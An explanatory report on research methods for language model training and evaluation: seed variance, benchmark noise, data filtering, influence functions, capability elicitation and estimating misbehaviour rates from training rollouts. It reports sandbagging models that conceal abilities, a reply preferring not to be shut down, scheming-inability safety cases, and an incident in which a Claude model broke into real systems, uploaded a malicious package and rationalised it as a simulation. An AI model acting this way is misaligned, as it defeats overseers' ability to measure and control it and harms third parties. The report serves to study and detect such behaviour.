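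Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training and whose test scores were unusually far from the average for their size. A developer who had trained only three of the ten models of that size would have had a 47% chance of including neither outlier, and would then have underestimated σ. The spikes are visible in the training logs, so it is worth checking the logs before blaming a poor score on the data. Van der Wal and colleagues could also recognise the two runs from statistics of their weights, but reliable predictions of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute.

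Larger models have fewer repeat training runs. At 1 billion parameters, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points for some recipes on most of its tests. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

### Which tests can separate recipes

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to measure how noisy a test is with less compute. Scores move up and down even between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

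The researchers, at the Allen Institute for AI, trained ten models of that size with different starting weights and another ten with different data orders. The more a test's scores varied between checkpoints, the more they also varied between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore define a test's noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score.

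Suppose 25 models average 40% on a test, with a best score of 44% and a worst of 36%. The signal is 8/40, or 0.20. If one model scores 39.5, 40.1, 40.6, 39.8 and 40.0 at its last five checkpoints, the standard deviation is 0.41 and the noise is 0.41/40, or about 0.01. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.

This is a good way to compare tests, but it does not replace repeated training. All the checkpoints in a run share the same seed, so an unlucky seed may lower the scores of all of them. Averaging the checkpoints gives a more precise score for that run but does not reduce the variation between seeds.

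Heineman and colleagues then tested whether the ratio predicts decision accuracy, the share of correct predictions about which of two datasets will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. They made these predictions for each pair of 25 datasets, using small models trained on them. Guessing would give 50%. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio did, with an R² of 0.63 across tests.

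The table gives some of their results for predictions from models with 150 million parameters. The last two columns replace the usual score with the bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer. This measure changes gradually even when the model's final answer stays wrong.

| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
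|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 85% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

TriviaQA shows that a high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy, and GSM8K's usual score was useless at this scale. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the tests, but decision accuracy is defined using the same measure for the small and large models. The 77% for GSM8K therefore means that small models predicted which large model would give the correct answers higher probability, not which would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder task of predicting large models' scores from the probability that small models gave the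 correct answer. This helped on programming tests, where decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%, but it did not help on two mathematics tests until they also used the probability measure for the large models.

A shorter test can separate recipes better than a longer one. Together, 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also indicate badly written questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But we would expect about seven by chance, so this evidence is weak.

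### How often small runs pick the right data

The models behind these predictions come from DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues built to test a common shortcut. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best-performing dataset for the large model, but they rarely train the large model on the other datasets to find out whether they chose correctly.

DataDecide has 1,050 models: 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds of each combination. The recipes include well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different quality filters or without sources such as code. Each full training run used 100 tokens per parameter. At the largest size, Magnusson and colleagues fully trained all three seeds and used their average result as the correct answer. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third seeds after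 a quarter of the training.

Ranking the recipes by the 150-million-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests put about 80% of pairs in the right order. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. These models need only about 2% of the compute of the largest ones. Fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it did no better for the same compute in any of the eight versions tested.

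Some of the 60 apparent mistakes may come from noise in the target ranking. If runs at the largest size have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. No method could reliably predict the order of two recipes that differ by less than that. Such mistakes matter little to the developer, because either recipe would have produced a similar model.

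More seriously, one recipe can overtake another as models grow, and a ranking at a single small size cannot predict this. The 80% figure suggests that this was fairly rare between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, although Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends cross often and could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

### Removing data and training again

Ranking recipes helps a developer choose one, but the recipes may differ in many ways at once, so the ranking may not show which difference caused a result. To measure what one kind of text contributes, the developer has to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Counterfactual memorisation makes this comparison for a single document.

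*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would lack knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon if its training data left that knowledge out. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were an "annealing" stage, with a larger share of instructions and specialist text.

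The filters used key terms that a language model listed from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program flagged every training document with at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing a trained classifier checked the flagged documents a second time, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%.

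The comparison model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over their remaining text, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a lower score could have come from less training instead of less biology text.

The public benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has four-option questions on topics such as dual-use virology, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

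On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models trained with "circuit breaking", a form of post-training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models did not appear to do worse than the unfiltered model on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

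Further training helped distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. But they could use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the prompt, so removing the documents had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them.

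The effect on dangerous knowledge is probably too large to be caused by the choice of random seed. The finding of no damage elsewhere is less certain, because the paper's error bars come from repeating the attacks on the models, not the pretraining. If σ is 1 point, a comparison of two runs could easily miss a loss of 2 points. The experiment also measures the effect of removing the whole group of documents, including harmless ones that happened to contain two of the terms, so it cannot identify which documents the model learned a particular fact from.

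O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models on documents containing false information about the subject. They expected scores to fall further, but scores often rose. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. Inferring a cause from what a document appears to teach can therefore be misleading.

Removing documents to find what caused a property may also work better for facts than for tendencies. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular set of facts. If so, a researcher looking for the cause of a tendency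 may find no manageable group of documents to remove.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Retraining a model once for every document would take far too much compute, so an influence function estimates from a single trained model how retraining would have changed it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied this old statistical idea to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

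Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a document z. In the simplest case, training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N documents. Now give z a tiny amount of extra weight in that average and ask how the best weights would move. For any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log probability of a certain answer, the resulting rate of change is

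influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It gives the direction in which moving the weights would raise that loss fastest, and the minus sign reverses it.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows a large movement where the loss is flat and only a small one where moving would damage predictions of the other documents.
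- ∇f(θ) gives the effect of small changes in the weights on f. Multiplying by it converts the estimated movement of the weights into an estimated change in f.

Dividing the result by N estimates the effect of adding one copy of the document. Reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing one.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, which it predicts for every input, and its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the average of the training examples. If 100 examples average 10, the gradient for a new example of 20 is 10 − 20 = −10. H is 1, and if f is θ itself, ∇f is also 1. The influence is therefore 10, so adding the example should raise θ by 10/100, or 0.100. Retraining with the new example gives θ = 1,020/101 ≈ 10.099, a rise of 0.099.

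The estimate is much worse for large groups. Suppose the 100 examples consist of fifty 20s and fifty zeros. The formula predicts that removing one 20 lowers θ by 0.1, so the estimates for all fifty add up to a fall of 5. But retraining on the fifty zeros lowers θ from 10 to 0. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the data stays in place, which is a poor assumption when a filter removes 8% of the documents.

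For language models, the Hessian H may have no inverse, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H that has no negative eigenvalues. Adding λI, where λ is a small positive number called damping, ensures that an inverse exists.

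The matrix is also far too large, since it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature in each of the main directions. Grosse and colleagues also considered only one type of layer and searched only part of the pretraining data.

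Grosse and colleagues examined a reply from an AI assistant that was asked to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training passages that most influenced the reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take results like this as evidence that such replies imitate behaviour in the training text rather than result from sophisticated planning. The evidence is indirect, because the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant but the influence was calculated using a pretrained model.

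Earlier studies had found that influence functions often predict the results of full retraining badly for modern networks. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function rather than with full retraining. This function describes what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit the extra document while penalising changes to its weights and its other predictions. Their method, EK-FAC, matched this target about as well as an older method that was far slower. But a document might matter because it helped the model form a new ability early in training, and small adjustments to the finished model would not show that.

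Influence estimates can be checked directly on small models. A researcher trains many models on different random subsets of the data and measures f for each one. The researcher then predicts f for each subset from the sum of its documents' estimated influences. If the predictions rank the models in nearly the same order as the measured values, the method works at that scale.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the formula to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. It first compared methods on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers and a single stage of training. EK-FAC scored 0.612 for the accuracy of its estimates. Restricting it to the type of layer that Grosse and colleagues had considered made the calculation about a quarter faster but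 lowered the score to 0.523. A rival method needed about 120 times as much compute for each pair of documents and gave poor estimates. These results are useful for choosing between methods, but the model was too small to establish how accurate they are at 52 billion parameters.

For now, influence estimates are more useful for finding documents that may have caused a property than for proving that they did. A developer can use them to select a few thousand documents out of billions, then train small models with and without those documents to measure the effect.

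### When the full run is too expensive to repeat

Developers seldom repeat their largest training runs, so they have to use smaller runs to answer most questions about causes. Even the models in *Deep Ignorance* each took only about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than 1/400 of the European threshold for systemic risk.

Small runs can show that a test is too noisy to separate two recipes, or that a claimed improvement disappears when repeated with new seeds. They also detect large effects well, such as the loss of knowledge after filtering. But even these results are strictly about small models, and they can fail to carry over to larger ones in several known ways.

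A small model may be unable to do the task at all. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from their curve fits because those scores varied too much. The GSM8K result in the table has a similar explanation, since researchers cannot tell which data improves mathematical ability more when the model solves almost no problems.

Training problems can also appear only at larger sizes. None of the 40 smaller runs in *PolyPythias* was an outlier, so a developer who studied only those sizes would have had no warning of the two failures at 410 million parameters. Causes can change with size too. Grosse and colleagues found that quite different passages influenced the shutdown reply in the two models they examined, so removing the small model's most influential passages from the training data might not change the large model's reply.

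The size of the increase in compute is another reason for caution. In DataDecide, going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies compute by about 50. Going from DataDecide's largest models to the European threshold would multiply it by about 14,000, and no public experiment of this kind has tested whether rankings hold across an increase that large.

A developer with only one large run per recipe can estimate σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, from smaller models. If σ is 1 point and stays the same at the larger size, a difference between two large runs must exceed about 2.8 points to be more than two standard errors. A smaller difference may be real, but the developer should describe it as a difference between two models and not attribute it to the recipe.

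Repeating only the end of a run takes less compute than repeating all of it. With the schedule that O'Brien and colleagues used, a developer could start from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens and rerun the last 50 billion with different data or a different order, using about an eleventh of the compute of the full run. Blakeney and colleagues used short runs late in training to estimate how well datasets would work from the start. Such reruns are real experiments on a large model, but they test only the effects of the text in the final stage, and every branch shares any chance effects from the earlier training.

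## Whether a low score shows that a model cannot do a task

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further to check whether the models lacked the biology knowledge or had it but failed to show it. Any low score could have either explanation. The difference matters most for dangerous abilities, where a developer may use a low score to justify releasing a model.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

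Solving a problem shows that a model can solve it, but failing shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and returns their results to it. With its weights unchanged, the model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

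Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of is called elicitation. Let S(m) be the model's score under an elicitation method m, which includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training. If M is the set of methods that matter for a decision, the model's capability is

C = the highest S(m) for any m in M.

A tester tries only some of these methods, so the best score they find, B, cannot exceed C, except through errors such as luck or contamination.

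The choice of M determines what the tester is trying to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairly narrow M. It defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs a much larger M, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

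When a tester tries several prompts, luck can make the highest score exceed the model's true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% with every prompt, and the tester tries each of 16 prompts on a different set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 16 will average about 59%. Testing the winning prompt again on new questions removes this bias.

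### The assumption behind an upper bound

*Safety Cases*, a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, sets out the usual argument from inability. A team chooses tasks that a model would have to manage before it could cause serious harm, then shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists as a separate premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability. In the notation above, the argument needs

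C ≤ B + d,

where d is the most by which the tester's methods could fall short of the best method in M. Suppose the best score is 20% and the model would be dangerous at 50%. The argument works only if d is less than 30 points, and the failed tests give no information about d. The tester can estimate it by trying the same methods on reference models, but then has to assume that the model under test is no harder to elicit than they were.

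Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify such an assumption in general, because no principled method shows whether elicitation has reached its limit. They are more optimistic about misuse by people, where M contains only what attackers could do. Evaluators then need to be better at elicitation than the attackers, but need not find the best possible method. Evaluators lose much of that advantage if attackers get the weights. An AI system acting on its own is a harder case because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

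Outside reviewers raised a similar objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities, such as stealth, that it would need to scheme against its developer. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an internal capability. The reviewers concluded that black-box behavioural tests alone could not give enough assurance for a very high-stakes decision.

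### Fine-tuning as a measuring method

Further training can reduce d. The tester trains the model on one correctly answered question, then on four, then on sixteen, starting from the original model each time, and measures the score on held-out questions after each round. If the model already has the ability, a few examples should be enough, because it only has to learn what kind of answer the tester wants. Learning the ability from nothing should take many more.

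The size of the improvement after training does not show whether the ability was hidden or missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the starting score can be the same in both cases, and that training can raise it in either. It helps to have a comparison model of similar size and design that is known to lack the ability, perhaps because its developer removed the subject from its training data. The scores in this table are invented.

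| Correct examples used in training | Model under test | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 58% | 14% |
| 16 | 70% | 21% |
| 256 | 72% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 68% |

By the last row, the two models have improved by similar amounts, 61 and 56 points. But after one example, the model under test has gained 46 points, while the comparison model has gained 2. One example can hardly have taught the model under test a skill that the comparison model needed thousands of examples to learn, so it probably had the skill already. If it had improved as slowly as the comparison model, it would probably have lacked the skill beforehand, unless it was resisting the training.

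An early jump can also come from learning the format of the answers. If the marking program accepts only "The answer is X", a model that writes just "X" gets zero until an example shows it the required format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The comparison model will not reveal this problem if it already answered in that format.

They also propose a way to express in bits how much training has added. For each of n training examples, the tester records the model's loss on the correct answer just before training on it. The excess description length is

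EDL = (sum of those n losses) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples).

Suppose a model's loss starts at 2.0 nats per answer and ends at 0.5. If one example causes the whole drop, the EDL is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 nats, or 2.2 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, it averages 0.75 nats above its final value, and the EDL is about 750 nats, or 1,080 bits. The model takes in 500 times as much information in the second case to reach the same loss.

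No set number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching it. The EDL also depends on the training settings, so the tester has to use the same ones for both models. Random answers give an EDL of about zero because they contain nothing to learn, so a low value suggests a hidden ability only if performance also rose. The paper supports the measure with proofs and simplified examples, which do not show how well it would classify a large commercial model.

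The tester also cannot tell from the type of training whether it created an ability or brought out an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it could not produce before, while reinforcement learning sometimes only makes existing behaviour more likely.

### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

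To check whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Each model's score with the password showed how well it could do the task. They then tried to recover that score by fine-tuning the model, without the password.

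A single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems. The multiple-choice test, MMLU, took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. On a fourth task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers never raised the model's score to the level it reached with the password.

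The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well below their own true level, however many examples they trained on. This seriously limits tests of abilities beyond those of human experts, because no one can write correct demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart make the same objection to using fine-tuning to find unknown kinds of security flaw.

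Reinforcement learning is an alternative when people can recognise a correct answer but cannot write one. It worked well on programming and code criticism when the locked models started from a reasonable level, but poorly on mathematics when they started from a very low one. One procedure ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts and trained on the best 64 from each round. A model that is right 1% of the time produces about six correct answers in the first round. If it is right once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 73% chance that none of the 32,000 attempts is correct, and the training then has no correct answer to reinforce.

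*Exploration Hacking* (2026) identifies another weakness of using reinforcement learning to elicit abilities: a model that recognises the attempt may conceal them.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability hidden by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. They tested this with 18-million-parameter models on an artificial task. Models trained from the start to withhold the ability needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models trained to withhold it afterwards. The number of examples was still small, but the difference shows that an estimate of d from one kind of locked model can be too low for another.

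### The UK AI Security Institute's games

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were withholding an ability, but an auditor would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a contest between two teams. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained.

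In the first phase, the auditors could use prompts, read transcripts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for deployment, Cedar, was underperforming on many tasks. Prompting especially misled them, because rewording the prompts improved some honest models as much as the dishonest ones. Activation-based tests for deception flagged Cedar, but they also flagged harmless quirks of other models, and the auditors did not trust the tests.

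In the second phase the auditors could fine-tune the models, and had up to 80 more person-hours. They trained on one correct demonstration at a time and measured the improvement. They exposed Cedar and cleared one of the honest models this way, but now misjudged Oak, a model that underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges. In total, they judged two of the five models correctly. The changes in score are more informative than the totals, which mean little with so few models. Tossing a coin for each model would produce two or fewer correct answers half the time.

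Fine-tuning on a single demonstration from the task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. The auditors had no time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity challenges during the game, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards. Oak's score rose by 35 points, compared with only 13 when it was given its password. Fine-tuning had therefore added about 22 points beyond what the model was withholding, either by teaching it something or by improving performance that the password did not affect. The procedure may also have exaggerated the gain, because it kept whichever version of the model scored best on the test during fine-tuning.

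Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the small model that the auditors used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. After one demonstration, most models got close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always replied the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

Demonstrations from other tasks were less reliable. Cedar's cybersecurity score rose by 17 points after it trained on a science question, but such demonstrations had almost no effect on Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either, although Taylor and colleagues cite earlier successes with that method, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025).

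Someone who only wants to know what a model can do may count the extra 22 points as part of its ability. Showing that the model underperformed on purpose requires separating the performance it withheld from the ordinary benefit of training, and no method in the game did that reliably. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible underperformance by training on the task. Their evidence comes from one team of auditors and two locked models built on the same original model, and they warn that a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might resist such training better.

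### OpenAI's upper estimate for an open-weight model

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, so it has a strong reason to find out beforehand what other people could make the model do. OpenAI tried to find out in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and some internal data.

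They first produced a version of the model that almost never refused a request. Developers often call such a version "helpful-only". It is useful for testing because refusing a question and not knowing the answer get the same score. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version scored above the human experts' baseline. The released model had never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals made no difference.

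The further-trained model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one of the company's own biology tests, and lower on the others. In cybersecurity, the training improved the model only slightly, and it remained below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field. OpenAI considers that a model at this level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

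Wallace and colleagues also considered attackers who try again after failing. They fitted a curve to the model's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security exercises. An attacker working on a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The number of attempts in M should therefore depend on the threat.

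Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why the true limit could be higher. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolding was simple, and more pretraining on documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Methods will also improve while the weights remain public. The study gives an upper estimate for a particular attacker in 2025, assuming OpenAI could elicit at least as much as that attacker. That assumption is plausible given the resources OpenAI used. However, they did not report checking the training method on a model with a known hidden ability, which would have given some idea of d.

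Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same training as gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. Overstating the danger is a reasonable way to err when deciding on a release, but the unequal training leaves the size of any difference between the models uncertain.

### What each test requires

Anyone who can query a model can vary the prompts, tools and number of attempts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classifies using a helpful-only version as black-box access, since the tester still only sends prompts. But the developer has to make and share that version.

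Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on a tester's own data at the grey-box level, while Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access. The boundary is unclear because a tester can use a fine-tuning service to train a model whose weights never leave the company. The tester uploads examples and queries the resulting model, which is enough to repeat the one-demonstration tests or draw a learning curve, as long as the service does not reject the examples. To calculate the EDL, the tester also needs the loss on each example before the model trains on it. A tester with the weights can choose any training method, including reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a way to grade the answers.

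Outsiders can download the weights of gpt-oss and could follow OpenAI's plan, but without the company's training software, internal data and budget they would probably get a lower best score, and so a weaker estimate of the model's limit. They would also struggle to find a good comparison model. The auditors in the UK games used a smaller public model, which may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. A developer can instead train a close copy of its model without the relevant data, or at least search the training data to check that a model had little chance to learn the subject.

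A lack of time also limits elicitation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most external evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the UK institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The auditors who missed Oak had a method that would have exposed it, but they ran out of time to use it.

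Black-box testing is enough when the model succeeds and the decision depends only on whether it can do the task. It is also enough for an airline that wants to know how a chatbot performs with the prompts and tools its customers will use. Charnock and colleagues think it may be suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. It can support a claim about misuse of a chat service if the testers are more skilled and persistent than the likely attackers and the weights are secure. If users can fine-tune or download the model, the tester also has to consider what the model could do after further training.

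## What checkpoints and training records show about behaviour

A reinforcement-learning run gives the developer an unusually large sample for estimating how often a model cheats, lies or ignores an instruction in ordinary work. Capability tests don't measure this, because they are meant to find the best a model can do. Developers have only recently begun to use training runs this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for such behaviour while it was still training.

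### From saved rollouts to a corrected rate

A reinforcement-learning run leaves behind its tasks, the rollouts, the reward for each rollout and the checkpoints. A rollout from a programming task typically contains the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. There are usually far too many rollouts for people to read, so the developer estimates a rate in five steps:

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same rollout would usually agree.
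2. Draw a random sample of rollouts from each part of the run.
3. Have a classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, flag the rollouts that show the behaviour.
4. Check some flagged and some unflagged rollouts by hand to estimate the classifier's errors.
5. Correct the flagged rate for those errors and plot it against the training step.

The correction uses two error rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean rollouts that it flags. If the true rate is r, then

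flagged rate = r × d + (1 − r) × f,

and solving for r gives

r = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

If the classifier flags 3% of all rollouts, catching 80% of real cases and wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. In 10,000 rollouts, it would flag about 200 of the roughly 250 real cases, along with about 100 clean rollouts.

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that judge other models, and notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

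For rare behaviour, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the 1% false-alarm rate came from 4 mistakes in 400 clean rollouts, its standard error is 0.5 percentage points. The true rate of the behaviour would be 1.3% if the false-alarm rate were 2%, and 3.75% if it were zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a classifier for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It detected 61 of 70 real cases and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With those error rates, a flagged rate of 3% would give a true rate of −0.2%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative prevalence is meaningless. In practice, the classifier cannot distinguish such a rate from zero.

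A low detection rate can make faults look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the faults in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, and concluded that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

Hand-checking a random sample is inefficient, since 500 rollouts would contain only about 13 real cases at a rate of 2.5%. Sampling the flagged and unflagged rollouts separately works better. Suppose reviewers read all 300 flagged rollouts and confirm 200, then read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged ones and find 5 real cases. That implies about 49 real cases among the unflagged rollouts and about 249 in total, or 2.5% of the 10,000 rollouts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for choosing which examples to label by hand to make the final confidence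 interval as narrow as possible.

The reviewers also have to repeat the check during training, because the classifier's errors can change as the model changes. Suppose the true rate of cheating stays at 2.5%, but the model's output mentions the cheating less often and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. The flagged rate then falls from 3% to 2%, so an uncorrected plot shows a drop in cheating even though the true rate is unchanged.

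### Rates from Anthropic's training runs

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The company searched its training records for the cause.

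A classifier flagged rollouts in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table gives the share of rollouts flagged at three stages of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
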